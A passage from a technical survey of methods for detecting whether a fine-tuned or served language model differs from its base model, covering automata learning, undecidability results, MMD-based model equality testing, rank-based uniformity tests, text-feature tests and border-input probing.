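Language models make part of the work easier. In the W-method, the tester uses most of the inputs to reach states and identify them. With a language model, the tester can reach a state by sending the text as a prompt, and does not have to identify it because the text is the state. If two models give the same next-token probabilities after every text, they also give the same probability to every answer. Testing exact equivalence therefore takes one comparison per state, but 2.5 × 10^255 comparisons are as impossible as 10^771 inputs. Testing only the single-token prompts would take 50 million requests to each model,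 at 390 samples per prompt, and there are another 16 billion two-token prompts.

The number of states would shrink if the tester could merge all texts after which the model behaves identically, as in the classical theory, where equivalent states are merged. Exact merging would probably remove few states, because even a small change in wording tends to shift the model's output probabilities slightly.

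### What the undecidability proofs assume

Some theoretical results seem to rule out any equivalence check, even with both models' weights. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. Chen and colleagues proved that equivalence is undecidable for recurrent language models, an older architecture that reads text token by token and keeps a summary of it in a list of numbers.

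Their proof compares two models that can only write the letter *a* or stop. The first model stops with a probability of 50% at every step. The second also simulates a computer program in its internal numbers, and its probability of stopping is the same unless the program halts, in which case it rises to 73% for one step. The two models are therefore equivalent if and only if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The simulation requires internal numbers with unlimited precision, and the comparison covers texts of unlimited length.

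Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtained the same result when they replaced the first model with a one-state probabilistic automaton. Therefore, no general method can confirm that an automaton exactly matches a recurrent model. Limiting the length of the texts makes the problem decidable, but it remains at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

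They also examined a tolerance *c* on the difference in probability for any single text. An algorithm can check this for models whose probabilities over finite texts sum to 1. It lists texts one by one until they account for at least 1 − *c* of the probability under each model. Every remaining text has a probability of at most *c* under both models, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than *c*. This standard is lenient for long answers. With a tolerance of 1%, two models that write completely different essays would pass as long as neither gives any single essay a probability above 1%. For texts up to a given length, the problem is still NP-hard, even with finite precision, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

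Similar results exist for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one, which amounts to comparing it with a transformer that rejects everything. This problem is undecidable for idealised transformers, even if their numerical precision grows only logarithmically with text length. It becomes decidable if the texts have a maximum length, or if every number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, but both versions remain very hard in the worst case.

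In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied simplified fixed-precision transformers in which each position takes information from only one other position at a time. They showed that checking whether two such transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. A transformer with a description of length *N* may correspond to an automaton whose number of states is doubly exponential in *N*, and the shortest text it accepts may be doubly exponentially long. When *N* is 10, 2^(2^*N*) is already about 10^308. A compact transformer can therefore behave exactly like one that rejects everything, except on texts far too long for anyone to send.

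The obstacle to testing deployed models for equivalence is the number of possible texts, not undecidability. The undecidability proofs need a network that can simulate any program, and *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) contains a proof that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do this. Such a transformer also cannot solve some simple arithmetic tasks for inputs of every length. Deployed models have fixed precision and a limited context window, so somebody with the weights of two models could in principle compare them on every text that fits.

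### Learning a small automaton from a language model

A tester could summarise each language model in a small probabilistic automaton and compare the automata with an efficient algorithm, instead of comparing the models on every text, but would still need to make assumptions. *On the Correspondence Between Conformance Testing and Regular Inference* (Berg, Grinchtein and colleagues, 2005) showed that learning a machine takes essentially the same observations as testing one. Observations that prove a black box matches a given machine are also enough to reconstruct that machine from scratch, and vice versa. Both proofs depend on an assumption about the number of states.

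Many learning algorithms follow a framework that Dana Angluin introduced in 1987, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the system's output for a particular text. An equivalence query checks whether the current hypothesis, an automaton, matches the system, and returns a counterexample if it does not.

*A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) adapts this framework to language models. Each state of the automaton has a probability distribution over the next symbol, and each symbol leads to exactly one next state. A membership query returns the language model's distribution over the next symbol, so the method needs more than black-box access.

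Consider a model that writes sequences of H and T. Both symbols are equally likely, except that after two or more Hs in a row, the next symbol is H with 90% probability. The algorithm starts with a one-state hypothesis, in which H always has a 50% probability. The equivalence query returns the counterexample HH, and the algorithm adds a second state for this text. The algorithm still treats H and the empty text as the same state, because the next symbol is H with 50% probability after either. The new hypothesis therefore never enters its second state, and HH is a counterexample again.

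This time, the algorithm finds that H and the empty text lead to different probabilities when one more H is added to each. That extra H is a separating sequence, and it reveals the third state. To find where a transition leads, the algorithm takes a text that reaches the state where the transition starts, adds the transition's symbol, and applies the separating sequences, much as in the W-method.

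Mayr and colleagues answer equivalence queries by random sampling instead of the complete test that an exact answer would require. For the *i*-th query, the algorithm draws at least (*i* ln 2 − ln δ)/ε texts and checks whether the hypothesis gives the right distribution after each. If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of all texts, the probability that the sample contains no error is at most δ/2^*i*. Over all queries, these probabilities add up to at most δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first query takes 74 texts and the hundredth takes 1,447.

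If the algorithm finishes, the tester can be 95% confident that the automaton is right on at least 95% of texts. This guarantee applies only to texts from the same source as the sample, which in these experiments was the model's training data. It also allows rare errors. Suppose the model in the example switched to 90% only after 20 Hs in a row. Fewer than one in a million random sequences of H and T end that way, so the algorithm would almost certainly stop with a single state.

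The tester also has to decide which distributions count as the same, since otherwise almost every text might need its own state. The tester can divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and ignore differences within an interval. With ten intervals, probabilities of 61% and 69% for heads count as the same, while 69% and 71% count as different. Alternatively, the tester can compare only the most likely symbol, so that 51% and 99% count as the same.

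This choice greatly affects the size of the automaton. Mayr and colleagues trained a recurrent model on a type of short DNA sequence, with four letters and an end marker. The learned automaton had 811 states with ten intervals, but 79 if only the most likely letter counted. For a model of computer logs with 30 symbols, no run finished within 10,000 seconds. The most accurate of the unfinished automata used three intervals and was wrong on 3% of the test logs. With ten intervals, the automaton had 7,289 states and was wrong on 62%. Llama 3's vocabulary is more than 4,000 times as large as the one in these logs.

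The same algorithm can compare two models without producing a complete automaton for either. It queries a combined system that returns the first model's distribution wherever the models agree and an error marker wherever they differ. If the algorithm finds the marker, the models differ. If it finishes without finding one, they are probably equivalent, subject to the limits of sampling. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

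Mayr and colleagues tried this on two transformers that predict the next character of malicious web requests. One had 27,000 parameters and the other 6.5 million, and both were more than 97% accurate. In a 60-second run, the algorithm found that their most likely next characters sometimes differed. They differed on the first character, so a single comparison on an empty prompt would have shown this. Learning a separate automaton for each model had produced high error rates even after 12,000 seconds.

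Carrasco and colleagues applied a later version of the algorithm to GPT-2, but restricted what the model could write. When GPT-2 could only write numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, statistical tests on 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from the automaton found no difference. When GPT-2 could use all 994 of its numeric tokens, the automaton reproduced the distribution of the first digit, but finer comparisons showed clear differences.

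The results also depended on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The researchers had GPT-2 complete a sentence about what a man "was trained in" with one of ten fields. The two most likely fields were medicine and engineering with one tokenizer setting, and art and math with another. An automaton therefore describes a model together with its settings, and the tester has to use the same settings for both models.

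With black-box access, the algorithm would also have to estimate every distribution from samples. Tappler and colleagues developed such a method for random machines like the coffee machine and proved that the learned machine converges to the correct one as the number of samples grows. But without an upper bound on the number of states, the method can only approximate equivalence queries.

These errors carry over when a tester compares the automata learned from a base model and a fine-tuned one. If the automata differ, the cause may be an error in learning. The equivalence check can return a text on which they differ, and the tester can then try that text on the models themselves. If the automata match, the models may still differ by amounts small enough to fall within an interval, or on texts missing from the sample.

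### Which assumptions hold for language models

The table compares the assumptions behind complete tests with what a black-box tester of a fine-tuned model can count on.

| Assumption | Language model |
|---|---|
| The same inputs always produce the same outputs | Fails if the software samples its answers. Nearly holds at temperature 0, although serving hardware can add randomness. |
| The tester knows the specification | Fails. The tester can only sample the base model. |
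| The set of inputs is finite | Holds, but there may be more than 100,000 tokens. |
| The specification covers every input in every state | Holds for texts that fit in the context window. |
| The tester can reach every state | Mostly holds, since a prompt can contain almost any text. A provider may add hidden instructions to it. |
| No two states are equivalent | Unknown. Finding equivalent states would require comparing the model's behaviour after every text. |
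| Both machines accept the same inputs | Holds if fine-tuning did not change the vocabulary or the context window. |
| The implementation stays the same during the test | Depends on the provider, who may replace the model at any time. |
| A reliable reset exists | Holds if a new conversation carries over no memory from earlier ones. |
| The tester knows a useful upper bound on the number of states | Fails. The vocabulary and context window give a bound, but it is far too large. |

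Randomness alone would be manageable, although it multiplies the number of samples needed for each comparison by several hundred, or by more if the tester wants to detect small differences. The lack of a bound on the number of states is a more serious problem, because sampling the same prompts more times does not make up for it.

To replace the bound, a tester would need another restriction on how fine-tuning can change a model. Huang and Peleska restrict their symbolic machines with complete lists of guards and output functions, but nobody has such lists for fine-tuned language models. Whoever does the fine-tuning can make a new behaviour depend on any phrase they choose.

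## Comparing samples of generated text

Even without a complete test, a tester can choose some prompts, sample answers from both models and run a two-sample test on them. To compare two coins, the tester only has to count heads. But most answers from language models are at least a sentence long, and almost no long answer appears twice, so counting how often each answer appears is of little use.

### Why counting identical answers fails

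Suppose a prompt has a million equally likely answers, and the tester samples ten from each model. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the probability that at least two of the 20 answers match is about 1 in 5,000. If fine-tuning replaced all million answers with different ones, the tester will also almost certainly get 20 different answers, so the samples will look the same in both cases.

Computer scientists call the general problem closeness testing. Given samples from two distributions over *n* possible outcomes, the tester has to decide whether the distributions are identical or at least ε apart. Here ε is twice the total variation distance. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved how many samples this takes if the tester accepts an error probability of one third. Up to a constant factor, the number is:

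max(*n*^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), *n*^(1/2) / ε²)

Their test counts how often each outcome *i* appears in the first sample (*X*ᵢ) and in the second (*Y*ᵢ), and adds up the following over all outcomes that appear:

Z = Σ [(*X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)² − *X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ] / (*X*ᵢ + *Y*ᵢ)

An outcome that appears twice in one sample and never in the other adds 1 to Z, while one that appears once in each sample subtracts 1. An outcome that appears only once across both samples contributes nothing, so if no outcome repeats, Z is zero however different the models are.

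If each answer is a single token from Llama 3's vocabulary, *n* is 128,256. To detect a total variation distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 22,000 samples, multiplied by the unknown constant. Estimating every token's probability to the same accuracy would take on the order of *n*/ε², or 3.2 million samples. For answers of 50 tokens, the formula gives more than 10^170 samples.

*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes the kind of case that makes the problem hard, in which the two distributions agree on all the common outcomes and differ only on rare ones. Most repeats then involve common outcomes, which carry no information about the difference. Lowering the error probability requires comparatively few extra samples. According to a formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), reducing it from one third to one in a thousand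 multiplies the *n*^(2/3) term by only about 1.8. The increase is larger if the test must also accept distributions that are merely close. Chan and colleagues note that the number of samples then rises from the order of *n*^(2/3) to *n*/log *n* for a fixed ε.

These bounds describe the worst case, and language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens at each position, but counting exact matches still works badly in practice. Gao and colleagues tried it on Llama-3 8B with about ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia passages, and it detected a version with 4-bit weights only 5% of the time. It detected the same change 77% of the time on programming tasks, where correct answers are more alike. A tester can avoid the problem by asking questions with only a few possible answers, but this doesn't test how the model writes longer texts.

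### Model equality testing

Model equality testing measures how similar the models' answers are, so it does not need exact repeats. The tester fixes a set of prompts and samples answers to them from each model. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 random 100-character passages from Wikipedia in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the paragraph. They sampled an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, or 250 per model, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens per answer.

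To compare the answers, the tester needs a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two answers. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = Σₜ 1{*a*ₜ = *b*ₜ}

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the tokens at position *t* match and 0 otherwise. If each word is one token, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" score 2. The tester pads shorter answers at the end. Answers to different prompts always score 0.

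The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these scores into a distance between the two models. If the models behave identically, an answer from the base model is on average just as similar to an answer from the fine-tuned model as to another answer from the base model. If answers from the same model are more alike than answers from different models, this suggests that the models differ. For *N* answers *x* from the base model and *N* answers *y* from the fine-tuned model, the estimate is:

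MMD = [Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)] / [*N*(*N* − 1)] − 2 Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / *N*²

The first two sums cover all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*, leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, which would always be perfect matches. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased with this correction. It therefore averages zero for identical models and can be negative.

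The tester gets a p-value from a permutation test. This involves mixing all the answers together, dividing them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculating the MMD, many times over. If the models are identical, it makes no difference which model an answer came from, so the original MMD should be typical of the recalculated ones. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the original.

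Suppose the base model answers a prompt with *ab* twice and the fine-tuned model answers it with *ac* twice, where each letter is a token. Two answers from the same model match at both positions, and answers from different models match at one, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. There are six ways to divide the four answers into a first and a second pair. The original division and the same division with the pairs swapped both give an MMD of 2. In the other four, each pair has one *ab* and one *ac*, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or 1/3, even though the models never gave the same answer.

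In a permutation test with two answers per model, the p-value cannot be smaller than 2/6, or about 0.33, because swapping the two models' answers always gives the same test statistic. The minimum is 2/20, or 0.1, with three answers per model and 2/70, or about 0.03, with four, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Instead of shuffling, the tester can repeatedly draw both samples from the base model and record how large the MMD gets by chance. Gao and colleagues did this for their main results, with 1,000 simulated comparisons. This method requires many more answers from the base model than the permutation test, which had similar power when they tried it on two of the models.

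### Which differences the Hamming kernel misses

With the Hamming kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If Pₜ(*v*) and Qₜ(*v*) are the two models' probabilities of having token *v* at position *t*, then for a single prompt:

MMD = Σₜ Σᵥ [Pₜ(*v*) − Qₜ(*v*)]²

The test therefore ignores how tokens combine. Suppose the base model recommends "buy gold" and "sell silver" equally often, while the fine-tuned model recommends "buy silver" and "sell gold" equally often. In both models, the first word is "buy" half the time and the second word is "gold" half the time. The MMD is zero, so the test can't detect that the advice has reversed, however many samples are drawn.

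With two other kernels, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. The all-substrings kernel counts every sequence of tokens that two answers share, and the one-hot kernel scores 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others. However, the one-hot kernel brings back the problem of exact matches, and the all-substrings kernel is very slow to compute. For most of the changes that Gao and colleagues tried, tests with the Hamming kernel detected the change more often than tests with either alternative at practical sample sizes.

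The test also compares answers only up to the maximum length. In the main experiments, a model whose answers changed only after the fiftieth token would have passed.

### How often the test detects a change

Gao and colleagues compared five models from Mistral and Meta with altered versions of each. Some versions stored the weights with 4, 8 or 16 bits per number instead of 32, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With a false alarm rate of 5% and 250 answers per model, the median power (the chance of detecting an alteration) was 77.4%.

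The test was much weaker against 16-bit precision. Its power rose only slowly with more samples, although other tests eventually reached full power. A tester may not mind missing this change, since running a model at 16-bit precision is common and accepted. But it does alter the output distribution, and this kernel largely fails to capture the difference.

Power also varied between models. The test detected 8-bit weights 79% of the time for Llama-3 8B, but only 8% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B. For Gemma-2 9B it detected them 6% of the time, no higher than its false alarm rate on that model. So a tester cannot assume that a power of 77.4% applies to the model they are testing.

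Commercial services often return text without showing how it splits into tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power. For Llama-3 8B, power fell from 93% to 38% against 4-bit weights and from 100% to 62% against the watermark. Collecting fifty answers per prompt instead of ten brought both back to about 100%. Using more prompts, with the same number of answers per prompt, also raised power.

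In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Amazon and all four from Perplexity. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

An endpoint can fail the test because of compressed weights, fine-tuning or a different temperature, and the result does not show which. In a separate experiment, the test detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 at least 97% of the time. The size of the MMD gives a rough idea of how much changed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. On programming tasks, endpoints with a larger MMD between them also tended to differ more in accuracy (*R*² =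 0.39), but some pairs had a large MMD only because they failed the tasks in different ways.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies model equality testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that passing the test does not prove that a service runs the model it advertises.

### Detecting fine-tuning on unrelated data

In the experiment most relevant to fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B Instruct on Wikipedia text that was similar to the test prompts but didn't overlap with them, and another on programming exercises. Each dataset had 1,000 examples. They updated all the weights, but used a learning rate of only 0.000001, so each training step changed the weights very little. They saved copies of the model during training and compared each with the base model on Wikipedia passages.

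The test detected the fine-tuning more than half the time at every stage, even after a single pass through the data (42 training steps). The test's power rose sooner for the model trained on Wikipedia. The model trained on code also continued Wikipedia passages differently after fine-tuning, although its training data did not require this.

This result is useful to a tester who does not know what the fine-tuning data contained, because ordinary prompts on an unrelated subject may be enough to reveal that training took place. It also suggests that changing a model's behaviour on one kind of text without affecting others is difficult. However, it comes from one model and two datasets, and from training that could alter every weight. It does not show that the test would detect fine-tuning designed to leave ordinary answers unchanged. A detection also does not show whether the model got better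 or worse at continuing Wikipedia passages.

### The rank-based uniformity test

A tester who can run the base model on their own computer can use its token probabilities as well as its text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues developed a test for this situation in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The tester generates 100 answers to each prompt from the base model but needs only one from the fine-tuned model, which can remain behind a black-box endpoint.

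The tester scores how unusual each answer is under the base model. At each position, the tester ranks all tokens by the base model's probabilities, with the most likely token at rank 1. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of the answer's token ranks. An answer whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 20 scores (0 + 0 + 3.0)/3 = 1.0. Zhu and colleagues compared this score with four others, including the answer's log-probability, and found that it best separated original models from altered ones.

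The tester then ranks the fine-tuned model's answer by score among the base model's 100 answers. If 37 of them score lower and none ties with it, its percentile is 0.37. If 37 score lower and four tie, the tester picks a random percentile between 0.37 and 0.41. When the two models are identical, the fine-tuned model's answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many prompts, the percentiles should then be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

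The Cramér–von Mises test checks whether they are. The tester sorts the percentiles from *n* prompts from lowest to highest, calls them *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and calculates:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

With five prompts, perfectly even percentiles would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which give the minimum ω² of 0.017. If the fine-tuned model's answers are unusual for the base model, the percentiles bunch near 1. For example, percentiles of 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 give an ω² of 0.79, which exceeds the 5% threshold of about 0.45, so the tester would report a difference.

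This test can also miss some changes. Two different answers can have the same score, so the test would not detect a model replacing one with the other. Opposite changes can cancel out because the test pools the percentiles from all prompts. For example, fine-tuning could make the answers more typical on half the prompts, with percentiles between 0 and 0.5, and less typical on the other half, with percentiles between 0.5 and 1. The pooled percentiles could still be spread evenly.

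Zhu and colleagues tested it on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained each model on 500 examples from either Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, or BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers about harmful subjects. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Each trial used 100 real user prompts from the WildChat dataset, a temperature of 0.5 and answers of up to 30 tokens. They also simulated a provider that sends only some requests to the fine-tuned model, and averaged the power over all shares from 0% to 100%.

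The test detected changes within the first of five passes through the training data, or about 16 training steps. Its average power was higher than the MMD test's for both models and both datasets, and all the tests became more powerful as training continued. Because it detected both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, a positive result is not evidence that a model has become dangerous.

The comparison with the MMD test was somewhat uneven. Both tests used 100 requests, but the MMD test sampled ten answers to each of ten prompts, while the rank-based test used 100 different prompts. Since Gao and colleagues had found that using more prompts increases power, some of the rank-based test's advantage may come from its wider range of prompts.

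The gap between the two tests was smaller on compressed models. Average power against 4-bit versions of three models ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 for the rank-based test and from 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test. Both tests had almost no power against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

The rank-based test was less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. For one commercial endpoint, the MMD test indicated a difference every time, and the rank-based test only 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

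### Tests on simple text features

A tester can compare a single property of each text, such as its length, instead of the whole answer. This doesn't require access to either model's probabilities. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measured about a dozen properties of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by models. These included word count, the share of long words, the variety of the vocabulary and the sentiment, which a program scored from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

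They compared the results with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, this test calculates the share of texts in each sample that are at or below that value. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of the base model's reviews and 65% of the fine-tuned model's have at most 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 0.25.

Five older OpenAI models were easy to tell apart with 8,800 texts per sample. Word count and the share of long words worked about as well as more elaborate measures. Some measures, including the frequency of common verbs and a standard readability score, were less reliable. Such large samples were not always necessary. In one comparison of how hard two successive models' texts were for GPT-2 to predict, the gap was 0.365. A gap of that size would cross the test's 5% threshold with about 30 texts per model.

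Large samples matter more when only some of the texts change. Dima and colleagues replaced a small share of one OpenAI model's texts with texts from its successor. With 11,000 texts per sample, the test on word count detected the change in 97% of comparisons when 3% of the texts were replaced, but never when 2% were. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2% replacement in 84% of comparisons. It never detected a 1% replacement, because the gap has to reach about 0.013 at that sample size and replacing 1% of the texts can move the underlying shares by at most 0.01.

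A tester who does not know which feature will change can test them all, with a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. This method detected every change of 4 points with 11,000 texts and every change of 3 points with 22,000, so it was only slightly less sensitive than picking the best feature in advance.

Feature tests can also find shifts that are hard to notice in any single text. Dima and colleagues added a sentence to the hidden instructions of Llama 3 70B calling it the "darkest and saddest" model ever, but told the model to ignore that sentence. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test clearly detected the change. Calling the model the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. These experiments did not compare a fine-tuned model with its base model.

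A feature test shows what kind of change took place, such as shorter or gloomier reviews. But, like the toxicity test of the coin-flipping pair, it cannot detect a change that does not affect the feature.

### Access, cost and power

The tests differ most in what they require from the base model. *DiFR* (2025) points out that model equality testing needs only samples, whereas the rank-based test needs the base model's token probabilities. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service therefore cannot use the rank-based test, but can still use model equality testing as long as the base model remains available to sample from.

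*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared adapted versions of both tests under harder conditions. The researchers wanted a provider to pass even if it used an unknown temperature, added default instructions or penalised repetition, so they raised each test's threshold until the test rarely reported a difference for any of 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected an endpoint that answered 10% of requests with a different model. In a separate check with settings closer to the original ones, model equality testing also failed to detect endpoints that did this for up to 25% of requests.

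This is probably because legitimate differences in settings can change the text more than substituting a small share of the answers does. A threshold high enough to tolerate a different temperature is also too high to detect the substitution. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, in which both models ran with the same known settings. A tester who can send the same requests to the base and fine-tuned models through one provider, with identical settings, may not need such a high threshold.

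Mei and colleagues also developed their own test, which scores each answer under the base model's token probabilities. It finds the temperature that best fits the whole set of answers, then counts the answers that remain very unusual. With the same 200 requests, its power to detect 10% substitution by the main substitute ranged from 33% to 100% across four settings. They did not try it on fine-tuned models, where it may work less well because it is designed to detect a few unusual answers and fine-tuning often changes all answers slightly. Fitting the temperature may also hide part of such a general shift.

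The table compares the tests at the sample sizes in these experiments.

| Test | Needs from the base model | Answers from the tested model | Evidence on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 answers | About 250 | Power above 50% after 42 steps of full fine-tuning, even on unrelated text |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 10,000 answers and token probabilities | 100 | Detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples |
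| Text features | 3,000 to 22,000 texts | 3,000 to 22,000 | None |
| Count of unusual answers (API-TAIL) | Token probabilities for each answer, plus local samples for calibration | 200 | None |

The two results on fine-tuning are not directly comparable because Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times that of Gao and colleagues, and trained different models with a different method. The rank-based test is the better choice if requests to the fine-tuned model are expensive and the base model's weights are available. Otherwise, model equality testing is the best-supported choice, and the tester can also run a few feature tests on the same answers at almost no cost.

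A few hundred requests cost little for a single comparison, but the cost adds up for someone who wants to check many endpoints every day. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that using border inputs, prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, can cut the cost to about a thirtieth of the next best black-box method's.

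## Choosing prompts that react to very small changes

More samples make any two-sample test more powerful, but a better prompt can help much more. Before sampling a token, a language model computes a number called a logit, *z*ᵢ, for each token *i* in its vocabulary. At temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). If only two tokens are plausible, their odds depend on the difference between their logits, divided by *T*.

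Suppose two tokens are exactly tied in the base model, and fine-tuning raises the logit of one by 0.05. At temperature 1, the odds move from 50/50 to about 51/49, and a tester needs about 25,000 samples from each model to detect the change with 80% power. At temperature 0.01, the same shift moves the odds to about 99/1, and roughly ten samples from each model are enough.

Now suppose the tester picks a prompt where one token leads the other by 2 logits. At temperature 1, the same shift moves the leading token from 88.1% to 88.6%, which takes about 61,000 samples per model to detect. At temperature 0.01, the second token has a probability of about 10^−87 before the shift and even less after it, so both models would give the same answer in any practical number of samples and the tester could not detect the shift.

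Researchers looked for sensitive inputs to other neural networks before they did so for language models. *VerIDeep* (2018) defines a "sensitive sample" as the input whose output changes most when the weights change slightly. The tester does not know how the weights will change, so the method estimates an input's sensitivity from how quickly each output changes with each weight. *TamperNN* (2019) describes algorithms that craft inputs whose predicted label changes when somebody alters a classifier. Detecting an alteration took far fewer queries with these inputs than with ordinary test inputs, but they could miss alterations below a certain size.

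Chauvin and colleagues showed how to find prompts that react to very small changes in a language model, using black-box access. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses border inputs, where the model's most likely first output tokens are tied or nearly tied.

### How much one sample reveals

To compare prompts and temperatures, Chauvin and colleagues derived a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for detecting a small change in the weights:

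SNR² = (1/*T*²) · *h*ᵀ *J*ᵀ *C* *J* *h*

Here *h* is the direction in which the weights change, and *J* lists how fast each logit responds to each weight. Their product, *v* = *Jh*, is the rate at which each logit moves when the weights move in that direction. The matrix *C* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ depends only on the token probabilities *p*. Multiplied out, the formula is the variance of the rates *v*, weighted by the token probabilities and divided by the squared temperature:

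SNR² = [Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ² − (Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)²] / *T*²

If all the logits rise by the same amount, the variance is zero and the output distribution stays the same. For two tied tokens whose logits move apart at rate *d*, the variance is *d*²/4. For small changes, the number of samples the best possible test needs is inversely proportional to SNR². The table gives SNR² in units of *d*² for the two prompts in the example.

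| Temperature | Two tied tokens | One token 2 logits ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | about 10^−83 |

Chauvin and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general. As the temperature approaches zero, SNR² falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit, and grows without limit if two or more tokens share it. They call this a phase transition. SNR² grows in the second case only if the weight change moves the tied logits apart, which almost every direction of change does.

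Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, although in theory these should almost never happen because logits can take any value. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small random variations in the serving system's calculations. A near tie also works if the gap between the logits is small compared with the temperature. For example, a gap of 0.001 gives odds of 52.5/47.5 at temperature 0.01.

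At temperature 0, a prompt can produce different answers only if the calculation varies between requests. Many endpoints also behave differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls this an unsolved mystery but suspects that some providers have special rules for temperature 0.

### Finding border inputs

To find border inputs, the tester sends a very short prompt, often a single token, three times at the lowest available temperature and compares the first token of each answer. If these tokens are not all the same, the prompt is a border input. Otherwise, the tester tries the next prompt.

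If a prompt has two equally likely tokens, the probability that *m* requests return both is 1 − (½)^(*m*−1), which is 50% for two requests and 75% for three. A limit of three requests per prompt is the most efficient unless more than three quarters of all prompts are border inputs, but it is barely better than a limit of two. If 1% of prompts are border inputs, finding one takes about 400 requests with a limit of two, 399 with a limit of three, and 456 with a limit of four.

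The researchers tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or one for every 50 to 570 requests. They also tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. At least one border input turned up on 78% of these endpoints, and at least five on 69%. Higher temperatures produced more border inputs, but these were less selective, because many prompts then give varied answers without a near tie.

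Border inputs are specific to a model. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on an endpoint for a different model were only 1.07 times as high as for other prompts. For the same model at another provider, the odds were 2.4 times as high. Providers of the same model are still far from full agreement on border inputs, so someone comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version should use the same provider for both. Otherwise, a prompt may stop being a border input merely because the provider changed.

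### Comparing which tokens appear

At a temperature near zero, the tokens tied for most likely have about equal probability, and all others have almost no chance of appearing. The tester can therefore ignore frequencies and check only which tokens appear. The basic version of B3IT reports a change if any token appears in one sample but not in the other.

If *k* tokens are tied and nothing has changed, a false alarm requires at least one sample to miss one of the tokens. With *n*₁ reference samples from the base model and *n*₂ later samples from the tested model, the false alarm rate is at most:

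*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

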